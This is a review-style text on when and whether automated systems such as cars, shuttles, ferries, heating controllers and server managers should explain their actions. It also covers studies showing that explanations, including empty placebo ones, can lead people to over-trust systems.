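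A system can explain an action in advance only if it knows what it will do. In the simulator, the researchers had scripted the events, so the announcements could be reliable. On a real street, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers almost 100 metres in seven seconds, and in that time the obstacle may move or another car may close the gap that the automated car meant to use. The World Economic Forum (2019) notes in an article on the experiment that advance explanations will depend on better information about the road ahead. Some actions, such as braking for a child who runs into the road, leave no time for an advance explanation.

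If the car announces a lane change and then stays in its lane, the announcement itself causes surprise. If this makes the car seem incompetent, false announcements could reduce trust more than correct ones increase it. Designers could have the car announce only plans that are unlikely to change, or use wording such as "may change lanes". Nobody in Du and colleagues' experiment heard a false announcement, so it cannot show how well either solution would work.

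Early explanations also take up attention, and many may be unnecessary. Shen and colleagues criticise the consensus that earlier is better for ignoring how much the need for an explanation varies between situations. Explaining a routine lane change in advance only interrupts a passenger who would never have wondered about it.

### On the road and in shuttles

In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) used mixed reality to show passengers explanations in real vehicles on the road. They varied whether the explanations showed what the car had detected, what its software was focusing on, or both. They also compared constant explanations with explanations shown only in risky traffic.

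Showing what the car had detected improved trust, perceived safety and awareness of the situation without adding mental effort, even though it didn't explain the underlying causes. The finding on timing was more tentative. Kim and colleagues conclude that a car could use its estimate of traffic risk to decide when to explain, particularly when passengers are overwhelmed with information. This is a good reason to give overloaded passengers less information, but it does not show that everyone prefers explanations only in risky traffic.

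For *TimelyTale*, another group led by Kim recorded when passengers on real roads wanted explanations. A hidden human driver made the car seem automated, and passengers were free to read or use their phones. The group then trained a model to predict those moments. Its most useful inputs were the car's motion and the passengers' physiological signals.

A model that relies on these signals may respond too late to explain a swerve in advance, because passengers feel the swerve only once the car has begun it. To explain earlier, the car would have to use its planned movements instead. Explanations on request have the same problem, since the passengers in Wiegand's simulator seldom asked until the car was already behaving strangely.

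Passengers on a bus may also be reluctant to ask. In *We're in This Together* (2023), 16 people tried automatic and on-request explanations in a short simulation of an automated shuttle bus, then discussed them in groups. They preferred automatic explanations on a screen that everyone could see, but only in unusual or safety-critical situations. Worry about how they would look to other passengers influenced their opinions. Pressing a button for an explanation could reveal that a passenger is nervous, which a shared screen avoids. Designers should consider this problem, although a study with so few participants is weak evidence of how common it is.

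A shuttle may be unable to explain its behaviour in advance when it meets a problem it cannot solve, even one as ordinary as leaves on the road. German rules require the vehicle to stop in such cases and wait for a remote operator. In its 2025 study, DLR varied whether passengers saw what the shuttle had detected and whether they learned why the shuttle and the operator made their decisions. Both kinds of information made the shuttle's behaviour more predictable to them, though there were signs that too much information could overload people.

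A stopped shuttle is a clear case for explaining *during* the action. Passengers have little to do while they wait, and what they need to know changes. At first they may want to know why the shuttle has stopped, and a few minutes later whether the operator has responded. However, DLR did not compare explanations given at different moments, and its results still need testing in simulators or real settings.

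### Waiting, or saying nothing

In a car, a short delay can be better than an immediate explanation if the passenger is busy. *When2Talk* tested this with 41 passengers in a virtual-reality car. For half the ride, a voice commented on every event as soon as it began. For the other half, the researchers had decided in advance whether the voice would comment at once, wait 20 seconds or say nothing. The table shows average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7, first for immediate comments on every event, then for the selective approach.

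| Event | What the passenger was doing | Selective approach | Felt interrupted | Found it useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | Comment at once | 1.9 → 2.5 | 5.9 → 5.9 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | Wait 20 seconds | 4.0 → 2.6 | 4.0 → 4.2 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Wait 20 seconds | 4.3 → 2.5 | 5.1 → 4.8 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching a video | Say nothing | 4.4 → 2.2 | 3.6 → 2.4 |
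| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Say nothing | 3.7 → 1.5 | 4.7 → 2.4 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Say nothing | 3.9 → 1.6 | 3.9 → 2.5 |

Waiting 20 seconds made people feel much less interrupted, with no significant loss of usefulness. Saying nothing also reduced interruption but was less useful. The researchers tested a delay with only two events, both of which still mattered 20 seconds later. A delayed warning about a pedestrian would probably have done much worse.

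The emergency vehicle result suggests some caution about small differences. The voice gave the same message at the same moment in both halves, yet people felt slightly more interrupted in the selective half, perhaps because a voice is more noticeable when it rarely speaks.

Average trust was almost identical with the two approaches, but individual responses differed. In the selective half, people who already trusted automated vehicles tended to have more trust in the car's decisions about when to speak than they did in the other half, and those who distrusted automated vehicles tended to have less (a correlation of 0.72). Some sceptics seem to have wanted proof that the car was paying attention. One participant said that a message about an event "confirms that the car noticed the event too". A message can reassure people even when they can see the reason for themselves.

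People may also have to think harder when the car gives no explanation. In that condition, participants' pupils widened more while they watched the road. Wider pupils often accompany mental effort, but they also respond to light and excitement, so this is only weak evidence that participants were working out the situation for themselves.

### Timing explanations by attention

If following an explanation and going without one both take mental effort, a system could try to explain when the total effort is lowest. Bairy, Hagemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Formal Concepts for Explanation Timing and Justifications*, proposed choosing when to explain according to the recipient's attention. Bairy and Fränzle (2024), in *Efficiently Explained*, turned this into a calculation.

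One example is an automated car that stops at a green light to let an emergency vehicle pass. If the car explains too early, the passenger may not yet realise there is a junction ahead, so the explanation doesn't help her. If it explains too late, she will already be looking around for the reason.

To predict when she will start looking, Bairy and Fränzle use a model of attention called SEEV, which psychologists developed for pilots:

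P(A) = S − Ef + Ex · V

P(A) is the probability that a person pays attention to something. It rises with how noticeable the thing is (salience, S) and falls with the effort of looking at it (Ef). It also rises with the product of how much she expects new information there (expectancy, Ex) and how valuable that information would be to her (V). At the junction, only expectancy changes much, and as it grows she becomes more likely to start searching for a reason.

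Bairy and Fränzle then assign a mental workload to each possibility. Hearing the explanation adds 0.3, and each second after it adds 0.1. Each second without an explanation adds 0.2 if she is not searching and 0.4 if she is. The software works backwards from the event, comparing the workload of explaining now with the expected workload of waiting another second.

For events between five and 15 seconds away, the best time to explain is three seconds beforehand. The researchers assign a penalty of 0.3 to the explanation and 0.1 to each of the three seconds that follow, for a total of 0.6. Explaining earlier would add 0.1 per extra second, while waiting longer would increase the risk that she starts searching. If the event is 16 seconds away or more, the model's best strategy is to explain near the start and give a reminder three seconds before the event.

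The calculation takes less than a second for events up to 20 seconds away, which is fast enough to run in a moving car. But Bairy and Fränzle call the costs "educated guesses", and different guesses could produce a different best time.

*Timing Matters* (Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, 2025) reports a first attempt to test the three-second figure on people. Seventeen participants played a computer game in which a word indicated which colour of coin to collect. They took 2.58 seconds on average to respond, which Bairy and colleagues regard as support for the model.

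The experiment is weak support because it measured how quickly people follow a one-word instruction and did not compare explanations at different times. A reaction time also cannot confirm a workload prediction that depends on guessed values. Three seconds may be too short even as a minimum warning time, because an average of 2.58 seconds leaves little margin for slower people, and the announcement about the oversized vehicle would take two or three seconds just to hear.

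The paper on the experiment also describes a 2024 study of AI systems by Chen and others, which compared explanations given before a decision, after it, at both times and not at all. Advance explanations helped people anticipate bias, and later ones helped them understand what had happened. People who received both judged more accurately how far to trust the system. Choosing a single moment to explain may therefore be a mistake for designers who want people's trust to match a system's abilities.

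### Heating, networks and ferries

Ranjan and colleagues argue that research on cars can guide the design of autonomous ships because both are self-driving vehicles. This seems reasonable for many questions about explanation, but the best timing, in seconds, probably depends on how fast the system moves and what its users are doing.

At three knots, the Trondheim ferry travels about 11 metres in seven seconds, so it could announce a stop seven seconds ahead by predicting events much closer to it than a car would need to. But its crossing is short, and if it delayed a message until a convenient moment, the passengers might already have left.

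Software on larger vessels can predict further ahead. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) describes software that explains collision-avoidance manoeuvres to a human supervisor. It simulates the future movements of the ship and nearby vessels in five-second steps, re-running the ship's planning software at each step. When the planner first departs from the intended course, the software prepares an explanation that the supervisor can read before the ship turns. The simulation stops when its predictions become less reliable, which limits the risk of false announcements. The researchers chose this timing on expert advice and for simplicity, not by comparing it with alternatives.

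A heating controller that plans to start the boiler at half past four instead of six could tell the owner hours in advance, while she can still object. If the night turned out milder than forecast and the boiler started at six after all, the incorrect announcement would do little harm. The worst time to explain would be during the action, because a message at half past four might wake her even if the boiler did not.

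In a network such as GridStix, the best time to explain a switch from WiFi to Bluetooth depends on whether the operator can veto it. If she can, she needs the reason before the switch. If she can't, an explanation the next morning may be better, because by then the network will have measured how well Bluetooth worked.

Some behaviour needs explaining only after it has happened many times. Announcing each change to the imaginary vacuum cleaner's schedule in advance would have annoyed its owners without showing them why their electricity bill was so high. *A Survey of Explainable AI* raises the possibility of waiting to summarise several actions together. A monthly note that lights had interrupted the cleaning on 12 nights would have explained the bill.

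## How can a system decide whether to explain?

The simplest way for a system to decide whether to explain is to follow a fixed rule. Newer methods estimate whether a particular person will be surprised, or whether an explanation would improve their decision enough to justify the time and attention it takes. These methods are better in principle, but they depend on facts about people that researchers have seldom measured.

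### Simple triggers

The triggers that Beyer and colleagues found include continuous output, user requests, and criteria that designers set in advance, such as a failure or an anomaly.

A heating controller might explain its behaviour continuously on a wall display. The owner would always have an explanation available, but Beyer and colleagues warn that so much output may cause users to overlook important content. She might miss a message about a failing pump, for example.

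A button for requesting explanations lets people choose when to get one, but it does not help those who are satisfied with a wrong theory of the software's behaviour or who approve its proposals out of habit.

A preset criterion lets a system explain its behaviour without waiting for the owner to ask. For example, the controller could send a message whenever it starts the boiler more than an hour earlier than usual. In a cold January, however, it would send one every night, long after the owner had understood the reason. If a faulty sensor started the boiler 50 minutes early, the controller would send no message. The designers have to guess which behaviour will need explaining, and the rule does not account for what the owner already knows.

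Designers can also combine triggers. Beyer and colleagues describe a concept by Fey and others in which a monitor inside the system produces an explanation under certain conditions, and the recipient can also ask for one. These requests cover some cases the designers did not foresee.

### Anomaly detection and false alarms

Designers can train software to recognise unusual behaviour instead of listing every situation in advance. Ziesche, Klös and Glesner (2021), in *Anomaly Detection and Classification to enable Self-Explainability of Autonomous Systems*, propose explaining only behaviour that people don't expect. They consider it neither achievable nor desirable for users to understand such systems completely.

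Ziesche and colleagues' software first detects anomalous behaviour, then assigns it to a class of behaviours with similar causes, so that the system has far fewer possible reasons to search through. It uses a recurrent neural network, which processes measurements in sequence and retains information about earlier ones. This suits driving, where a sharp turn may be normal after one series of events and strange after another. The model car mentioned earlier uses this method, and the researchers intend the software to become part of an explanation component that engineers could add to any autonomous system.

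Even a good detector of surprising behaviour can trigger mostly unnecessary explanations if such behaviour is rare. Suppose 20 of a car's next 1,000 manoeuvres will surprise its passenger. A detector catches 90% of these, which is 18, but also raises a false alarm for 5% of the other 980, which is 49. The passenger hears 67 explanations but needed only 18. The following table compares this with explaining everything and with a more selective detector.

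| Trigger | Explanations given | Needed explanations given (out of 20) | Share of explanations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain every manoeuvre | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Detector with 5% false alarms | 67 | 18 | 27% |
| Detector with 1% false alarms | 28 | 18 | 65% |

Catching all 20 surprising manoeuvres would raise the share of the system's explanations that are needed only from 27% to 29%. Designers gain much more by reducing false alarms.

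Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge such a detector. In this example, the detector with 5% false alarms classifies about 95% of the manoeuvres correctly, while a useless detector that never raised an alarm would classify 98% correctly.

The problem is smaller when people need explanations more often. If 70 of the 1,000 manoeuvres were surprising, the same detector would give about 110 explanations, and 63 of them would be needed. But surprises tend to become rarer as people get used to a system. A detector that seems helpful in the first week could become a nuisance by the third month, even if the detector itself hasn't changed.

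A detector trained on the system's behaviour may also misjudge what surprises a person. Emergency braking is rare, but a passenger who can see a child in the road does not find it strange. Something the car does every day may still puzzle a newcomer. To predict surprise, the software needs some model of what the recipient expects.

### Comparing behaviour with expectations

Engineers can calculate whether behaviour conflicts with expectations if they can write those expectations down precisely. Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey (2026), in *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems*, do this for a wind turbine that explains its behaviour to the control system of its wind park.

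The control system has a simple model of the turbine with three states: shut down, running at reduced speed and running normally. The turbine's model has more states, such as adjusting the blades, and takes account of the wind and the turbine's battery. When the control system orders normal operation, its model predicts that the turbine will run normally.

Alkhiyami and colleagues turn both models, together with each machine's assumptions, into logical formulas. Software called a solver then looks for a sequence of states that satisfies them all. If it finds one, the turbine can meet the control system's expectations, and no explanation is needed. If none exists, the solver returns a set of statements that cannot all be true. The software removes the turbine's assumptions from this set one at a time, starting with the highest-weighted, until the remaining statements are consistent. The removed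 assumptions form the explanation.

In the example, the turbine adjusts its blades instead of running normally because the wind has exceeded 100 metres per second. (No real turbine would still be running at that speed, but the number does not affect the method.) Wind speed is the explanation because the turbine could have obeyed the instruction to run normally if the wind had been weaker.

A second example shows that the weights matter. A traffic controller orders a car to proceed, but the car stops for a pedestrian. Removing either the statement that there is a pedestrian or the rule that cars stop for pedestrians would resolve the conflict. The software reports the pedestrian, which is probably what a person would want too. But the rule might be a more useful explanation in a dispute about whether the car should have stopped.

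The method is precise, but it can be slow. The calculation took 0.22 seconds with ten turbine states and 72 seconds with 31 states and longer sequences. Adding cars to the traffic example increased the time much less, to 0.6 seconds for ten cars. Alkhiyami and colleagues consider the method infeasible for real-time use and plan to store explanations for expected problems in advance. That would be faster, but the system would again depend on designers to foresee what needs explaining.

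The larger difficulty with people is that their expectations aren't written down. A control system has a definite model of the turbine, but the owner of a heating controller may have only a vague idea of how it works, and other members of her household may have different ideas.

### Learning what each person expects

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) proposes a simple way to track one person's expectations. Its example is a household robot that chooses plans based on its goals and its beliefs about its surroundings. A user asks the robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher. She expects it to go to the table first, since the table is closer, but it goes to the dishwasher because it has to open the door before its hands are full.

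For each action *a*, the robot keeps a set *N*(*a*) of the actions that the user expects to follow it. When the robot adopts a plan, it goes through the actions in order and does the following:

1. It checks whether the next action is in the set for the current one.
2. If it is, the robot gives no explanation.
3. If it is not, the robot marks the next action for explanation and adds it to the set.

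The robot therefore explains each new sequence once and then treats it as familiar. If the sets start empty, the robot explains every pair of consecutive actions the first time it occurs. Designers can avoid many of these explanations by adding obvious pairs in advance, such as opening a door and going through it. The robot can also keep separate sets for different people, because someone who did not hear the request to clean the kitchen may need to know why the robot is going there.

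Wang and colleagues based this trigger on a survey of 33 people from academic institutions, who read about surprising things a kitchen robot might do. Across 120 answers, each additional point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). Someone with an even chance of wanting an explanation at one level of surprise would have a 77% chance at the next level up.

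This supports using surprise as a trigger, but the survey respondents only imagined the robot, and saying yes to an explanation had no downside for them. The interval may also be too narrow, because the analysis seems to treat the 120 answers as independent even though each person gave several.

The survey also suggests that whether a system should explain depends on what it can say. On a five-point scale of usefulness, explanations that gave the main circumstances behind an action averaged 4.4, while those that gave only the action averaged 1.5. A robot that can say only "I am going to the dishwasher" therefore has little reason to speak.

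The rule needs little computation and limits the number of explanations. A robot with 20 kinds of action has only 400 possible pairs, so each user could receive at most 400 explanations. But one explanation of each pair may not always be enough. A heating controller that followed this rule would explain the first early start on a cold night but none of the later ones, even if a broken thermometer caused one of them. Designers could reduce this risk by recording the reason along with the action, so that a familiar action with a new reason would trigger a new explanation.

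The rule also uses only the order of actions, so it would miss a car that stopped for 20 seconds instead of five, or a vacuum cleaner whose schedule changes were individually unremarkable but added up to a large electricity bill. Wang and colleagues ran the method in a simulated household but have not yet tested whether real users think it explains the right things.

### Detecting confusion

A system could also wait for signs that someone is confused. Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Explanation Needs*, asked 66 people to recall when they had needed an explanation from software they had recently used, and what they did. The researchers identified 17 kinds of behaviour that software could detect. The most common, going back and forth between parts of the program, accounted for 44 of the 156 descriptions. Others included cancelling a task, repeating an action, clicking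 repeatedly, and restarting the program.

The participants described 35 needs for explanation about the software's behaviour, and about 90% of these came with actions that software could have detected. Only one of the 11 needs about privacy and security came with such actions, so someone may wonder where her data goes without showing any sign of it.

These figures do not show how many false alarms such a trigger would cause, because Deters and colleagues asked what people did when they needed an explanation, not how often they did the same things without needing one. People go back and forth through menus for many reasons, so false alarms could be very common. The right threshold also varies. A person who enters a wrong password once has probably mistyped it, but after several attempts she may need help.

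Deters and colleagues also list eight kinds of software event that may create a need for explanation, such as an unusually long loading time, a crash, or the first use of a function after an update. A system can detect these without watching its user. Participants mentioned frowning and sighing too, but software would need a camera or microphone to detect them. Biometric data such as pulse measurements have not yet proved reliable enough.

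A boiler's owner does not navigate menus while it heats her house, but she can cancel an early start. That could mean that she does not understand it, or that she understands it and would rather sleep. The controller cannot observe which is true, but it can estimate a probability. Suppose, for illustration, that it begins with a 50% chance that she does not understand. Owners who do not understand early starts cancel them on 60% of mornings, and owners who do understand cancel them on 10%. After one cancellation, the probability that she does not understand is:

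(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.86

If she lets the next early start go ahead, the probability falls to 73%. The controller could send an explanation whenever the estimate passes a chosen level.

*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of this general kind, called a partially observable Markov decision process. It links things the system cannot observe, here the user's attention and understanding, to things it can observe, such as the user's feedback. The paper's software, COMPASS, uses this model to choose the tone, level of detail and structure of explanations that a language model writes about plans for robots and human workers. Feedback is optional because answering questions about explanations is itself a burden.

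COMPASS is designed to make users more likely to accept an explanation, which is different from accepting the system. It explains on request, so it decides how to explain but not whether to. Vázquez and colleagues tried it on construction and farming examples, with 32 people judging explanations, and regard the results as a basis for longer studies. A similar model could help a system decide whether to explain if designers also specified the benefit of a needed explanation and the harm of an unnecessary one.

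### Weighing benefits against costs

Surprise is only a rough guide to whether an operator needs an explanation. An adaptation may surprise her without affecting her decision, or she may approve a disastrous one without being surprised. When the operator can veto adaptations, designers can instead ask how an explanation would change her decisions.

Li, Adepu and colleagues (2020), in *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop*, treat explaining as one of the actions a system can choose. The operator is "on the loop", meaning she supervises the system and steps in when a decision looks questionable. They describe each explanation by the information it conveys, the change it makes in the operator, and its drawbacks, which are the delay and the possibility that she makes a bad judgement.

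The system decides whether to explain by probabilistic model checking. Engineers first write a model that lists the possible states of the system and its surroundings, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each new state, and a score for the results. A program called a model checker then calculates which choice of actions gives the highest expected score. If those actions include an explanation, the system gives one.

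Garlan (2021), in *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, shows how engineers can put such a question to a model checker:

⟨⟨a⟩⟩ R<sub>max=?</sub> [F success]

Here *a* is the party whose strategy the program should find, R is the expected reward and F means "eventually". The program therefore computes the highest expected reward that *a* can secure on the way to success. Other questions can cover parties acting together, such as whether the software and the operator have a joint strategy that succeeds with probability above 0.8.

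*Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to a news website that may be under a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a site with traffic to keep readers out. It uses PRISM-games, a model checker for situations where several parties choose actions. A sudden rise in traffic might also come from a big news story, and an operator who has seen the headlines may know which it is. An explanation of what the software has inferred could help her decide, but any attack would continue while she read it. According to Garlan and Schmerl's project report, *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security* (2020), the choice depends on the operator's capability and the effort needed to generate an explanation.

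The group has since extended the approach. Adepu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems*, evaluated it on a realistic industrial control system whose operator can override adaptations. Li, Cámara and colleagues (2021), in *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems*, used similar reasoning to decide when to warn people about a coming task. Their example is a robot and a human delivering goods together, and their model includes the human's level of training and the chance that the person ignores the warning. In an abstract listed by CPS-VO, an online library for research on computer-controlled physical systems, the researchers add personality traits and illustrate them with a game called Grid.

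### A worked example

For example, software that manages a server cluster might propose an adaptation that an operator can approve or veto. The numbers here are illustrative. The adaptation has a 0.9 probability of being right. Approving it is worth 10 if it is right and −30 if it is wrong, and vetoing it is worth 0.

An explanation reduces the share of right adaptations that the operator vetoes from 20% to 5%, and increases the share of wrong ones she vetoes from 50% to 80%.

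| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and right | 0.9 × 0.80 × 10 = 7.20 | 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 = 8.55 |
| Approved and wrong | 0.1 × 0.50 × −30 = −1.50 | 0.1 × 0.20 × −30 = −0.60 |
| Expected value | 5.70 | 7.95 |

The explanation raises the expected value by 2.25, so it is worth giving if its drawbacks reduce the value by less than that. If each second of delay reduces the value by 0.05, for example, the explanation is worth giving as long as it delays the decision by less than 45 seconds.

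More than half of the gain, 1.35, comes from good adaptations that the operator no longer vetoes. Catching more of the bad ones adds only 0.90, because they are rare. Without an operator, the software would carry out every adaptation and average 6.0, so in this example an operator who gets no explanations slightly lowers the average.

The same numbers give a rule for deciding case by case. If the software estimates that an adaptation is right with probability *p*, the gain from explaining it is:

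0.15 × 10 × *p* + 0.30 × 30 × (1 − *p*) = 9 − 7.5*p*

If an explanation carries a penalty of 3, the software should explain only adaptations that it calculates are less than 80% likely to be right. This rule would save the operator's attention, but it has the serious flaw of not exposing errors that the software makes with high confidence. In the earlier example of the unplugged monitoring station, the software might calculate a 99% chance that it could switch off the servers. It would then give no explanation, and the operator would not see the false premise. Designers could guard against this by requiring an explanation for any adaptation that would do serious harm if it were wrong, whatever the software's confidence.

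The same approach can help designers choose how sensitive an anomaly detector should be. The detector that gave 67 explanations, 18 of them needed, is better than giving no explanations if the benefit of a needed explanation is at least 3.7 times the burden of attending to any one explanation. That is probably true for a ferry's emergency stop, and less likely for a routine change of speed.

### Estimating how people will respond

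The result of such a calculation depends on the veto rates, which are hard to know for a real operator. In the worked example, suppose the explanation is persuasive but not informative, so that the operator vetoes only 5% of adaptations, whether they are right or wrong. The expected value is then 5.7, the same as without an explanation, and the effort of explaining is wasted. A model checker would calculate the expected value correctly from whatever veto rates it was given, even if they didn't match the real operator's.

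An evaluation in a simulated system can show which explanations the method would choose and how the choice changes with the assumptions. Real people must take part to test whether operators respond as assumed in the model.

Garlan reports a related experiment in which 99 participants received a set of priorities for a robot, such as avoiding collisions even if the journey takes longer. They then saw the robot's planned route and judged whether it was the best one for those priorities. In half of the 48 scenarios it was not. Fifty participants saw the route with its expected travel time, risk of collision and intrusiveness. The other 49 also saw an alternative route and the robot's reason for rejecting it, for instance that it would save a minute but double the expected number of collisions.

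Participants who received the explanations were 3.8 times more likely to judge the plan correctly (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1), though this figure presumably refers to odds, since it comes from a logistic regression. Their confidence was also 0.42 points higher on a five-point scale. Participants without explanations tended to agree with the robot even when its plan did not suit their priorities.

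If the server operator's odds of deciding correctly improved by the same factor, she would veto 79% of wrong adaptations instead of 50%, and approve 94% of right ones instead of 80%. These rates are close to the illustrative numbers and would make the explanation worth about 2.1, or between 1.3 and 2.6 across the confidence interval. An explanation with a penalty of 2 would therefore be worth giving on the best estimate, but its true value could be below 2.

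That range probably understates the uncertainty. The participants had to notice when a robot's priorities differed from theirs, whereas the server operator has to notice a false premise. The experiment also provides little evidence about a trained operator who must decide during an attack. A single average also leaves out differences between people. Experts who would judge an adaptation correctly without an explanation gain little from one, and beginners who cannot follow the explanation may also gain little.

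A system could try to estimate the veto rates from its own operator's decisions by explaining some proposals and not others. But if only one adaptation in ten is wrong, it would collect the most important data slowly. It would need about 780 proposals, 78 of them wrong, to have an 80% chance of detecting that explanations raise the veto rate for wrong adaptations from 50% to 80%. It would also have to find out which proposals were wrong, which is difficult when a veto prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened. Pooling data from many operators would be faster, but the estimates would describe an average operator and could be wrong for the system's own operator.

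## Can an explanation win trust that the system has not earned?

Explanations can lead people to trust a system more than it deserves. In some experiments they made people more likely to follow software when it was wrong, and even a reason that gives no information may make people more compliant. Explanations can also make people lose trust in a system that deserves it. The effect seems to depend largely on how easily people can check what an explanation tells them, and the owner of an adaptive system often can't check it at all.

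### Reasons that say nothing

The idea of testing empty reasons comes from psychology. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, suspected that people often respond to the form of a request without considering its meaning. In their experiment, 120 people were about to use a copying machine at a New York university when a researcher asked to go first. The researcher gave no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The empty reason is a placebo explanation, which adds no information because everyone using the machine makes copies.

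The favour counted as small if the researcher had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the researcher had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues conclude that people follow a familiar script when little is at stake, but consider the reason they are given when agreeing would take some effort.

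The famous experiment is weak evidence. Only 15 people heard the small request without a reason and 15 heard it with the empty one, so the gap between 60% and 93% is a difference of five people. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that the gap is just over two standard errors and points out that the researchers could have made many other comparisons. He also cites follow-up studies by Folkes from 1985, in which people at copying machines were less likely to give way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who said "because I feel really sick". Folkes did not reproduce the original result, although the requests were partly different. The original figures also do not support the popular claim that any reason works, because the empty reason made no difference to large favours.

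*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea with a nutrition app. Thirty people used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. She disliked salad and preferred to eat something else if that would not affect the result too much. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people received no explanations, ten received real ones, and ten received placebo explanations such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

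| Out of ten people in each group | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt that they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |

With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between no salads and four about 9% of the time. One of the placebos also included a promise directly relevant to the mother's wishes, that the recommended meal would give the best result. Only the reason it gave, that the algorithm had calculated this, was empty. The four people in this group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for her, so they may have been responding to the promise.

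The row on understanding is still worrying, because eight of ten people felt they understood an algorithm they had learned nothing about. A heating controller could probably produce the same feeling with the message "The boiler started early because the controller calculated that it should", which is true but gives the user no useful information.

Eiband and colleagues suggest comparing real explanations with placebos as well as with silence. This is a good idea because most experiments on trust have compared an explanation with no explanation. Some of the small average gain in trust may therefore come from the presence of a message rather than its content.

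### Following wrong advice

An empty explanation does limited harm if the system is right. The greater danger is over-reliance, or accepting the system's output when it is wrong.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that many earlier experiments that seemed to show that explanations improve people's decisions used software much more accurate than its users. In one, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with help from software that explained itself, but the software alone was right 87% of the time. With a gap that large, anything that makes people follow the software will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand it.

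Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and software were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law-school admission test. The software got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions right. People who had its help saw its recommendation and confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for an answer to the test question.

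Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the confidence score and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. Explaining the recommended answer tended to help people when the software was right, but on beer reviews and test questions it made them less accurate when the software was wrong.

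Book reviews were an exception, where the explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the software was wrong. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so participants could see that it was wrong and may have learned to rely on it less. One participant stopped taking its advice after two errors.

Better explanations did not solve the problem. For the reviews, the researchers also tried highlights chosen by a team member instead of by LIME, and accuracy was no higher. They then had the software show reasons for both possible answers when its confidence was low. People agreed with its uncertain recommendations less often, but they were not significantly more accurate.

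### When checking is cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that over-reliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If following the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, they may as well skip the explanation. For example, highlighting words in a book review does not save a careful reader from reading the rest.

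Five studies tested this with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. Software suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares) but not in small or medium ones. Solving a large maze is hard, but following a coloured line and looking for a wall is fairly easy. Written directions such as "left, up, right" described the same path but were laborious to follow, and people who received them accepted wrong answers about as often as people with no explanation.

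Two further results fit the theory. People relied less on wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. When the software coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, no participant accepted a wrong exit, but only 15 people saw this version.

The reply is convincing for mazes, but mazes are unusually favourable because the explanation contains a proof. An unbroken path from the start to an exit shows that the exit is right, however the software found it. The path would be just as useful if a second program drew it afterwards. An explanation can therefore help people check an answer without accurately describing how the system reached it.

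Adaptive systems vary in how well they can offer such a check. The server operator could recognise the unplugged monitoring station, and a ferry passenger can look for the kayak. But if the owner of a heating controller reads that starting the boiler at six, as usual, would have left her rooms at 17 degrees, she can test this only by letting it start at six on a freezing night.

Designers can sometimes give users the evidence they need to check a system's advice. In a hypothetical example from Leue and colleagues, an ambulance driver approaches a junction that he cannot see clearly and asks a traffic-management system for the safest way through. The system sends him a route and live pictures of the junction, so he can check the route before following it.

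A later experiment shows that giving people the evidence may not be enough. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people rated six job applicants using an algorithm's suitability scores. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as work experience and English skills, had affected each score. When a score was too low, the bars were too low as well. In one chart, an applicant's final grade counted heavily against them, although the CV on the same page showed that the grade was above average.

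The researchers had expected the charts to expose such errors, but people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who did not. They also felt that they understood the algorithm better. The finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs replication, but it agrees with the results for beer reviews and test questions. Comparing five bars with a CV takes little effort, though more than glancing at a line that turns blue.

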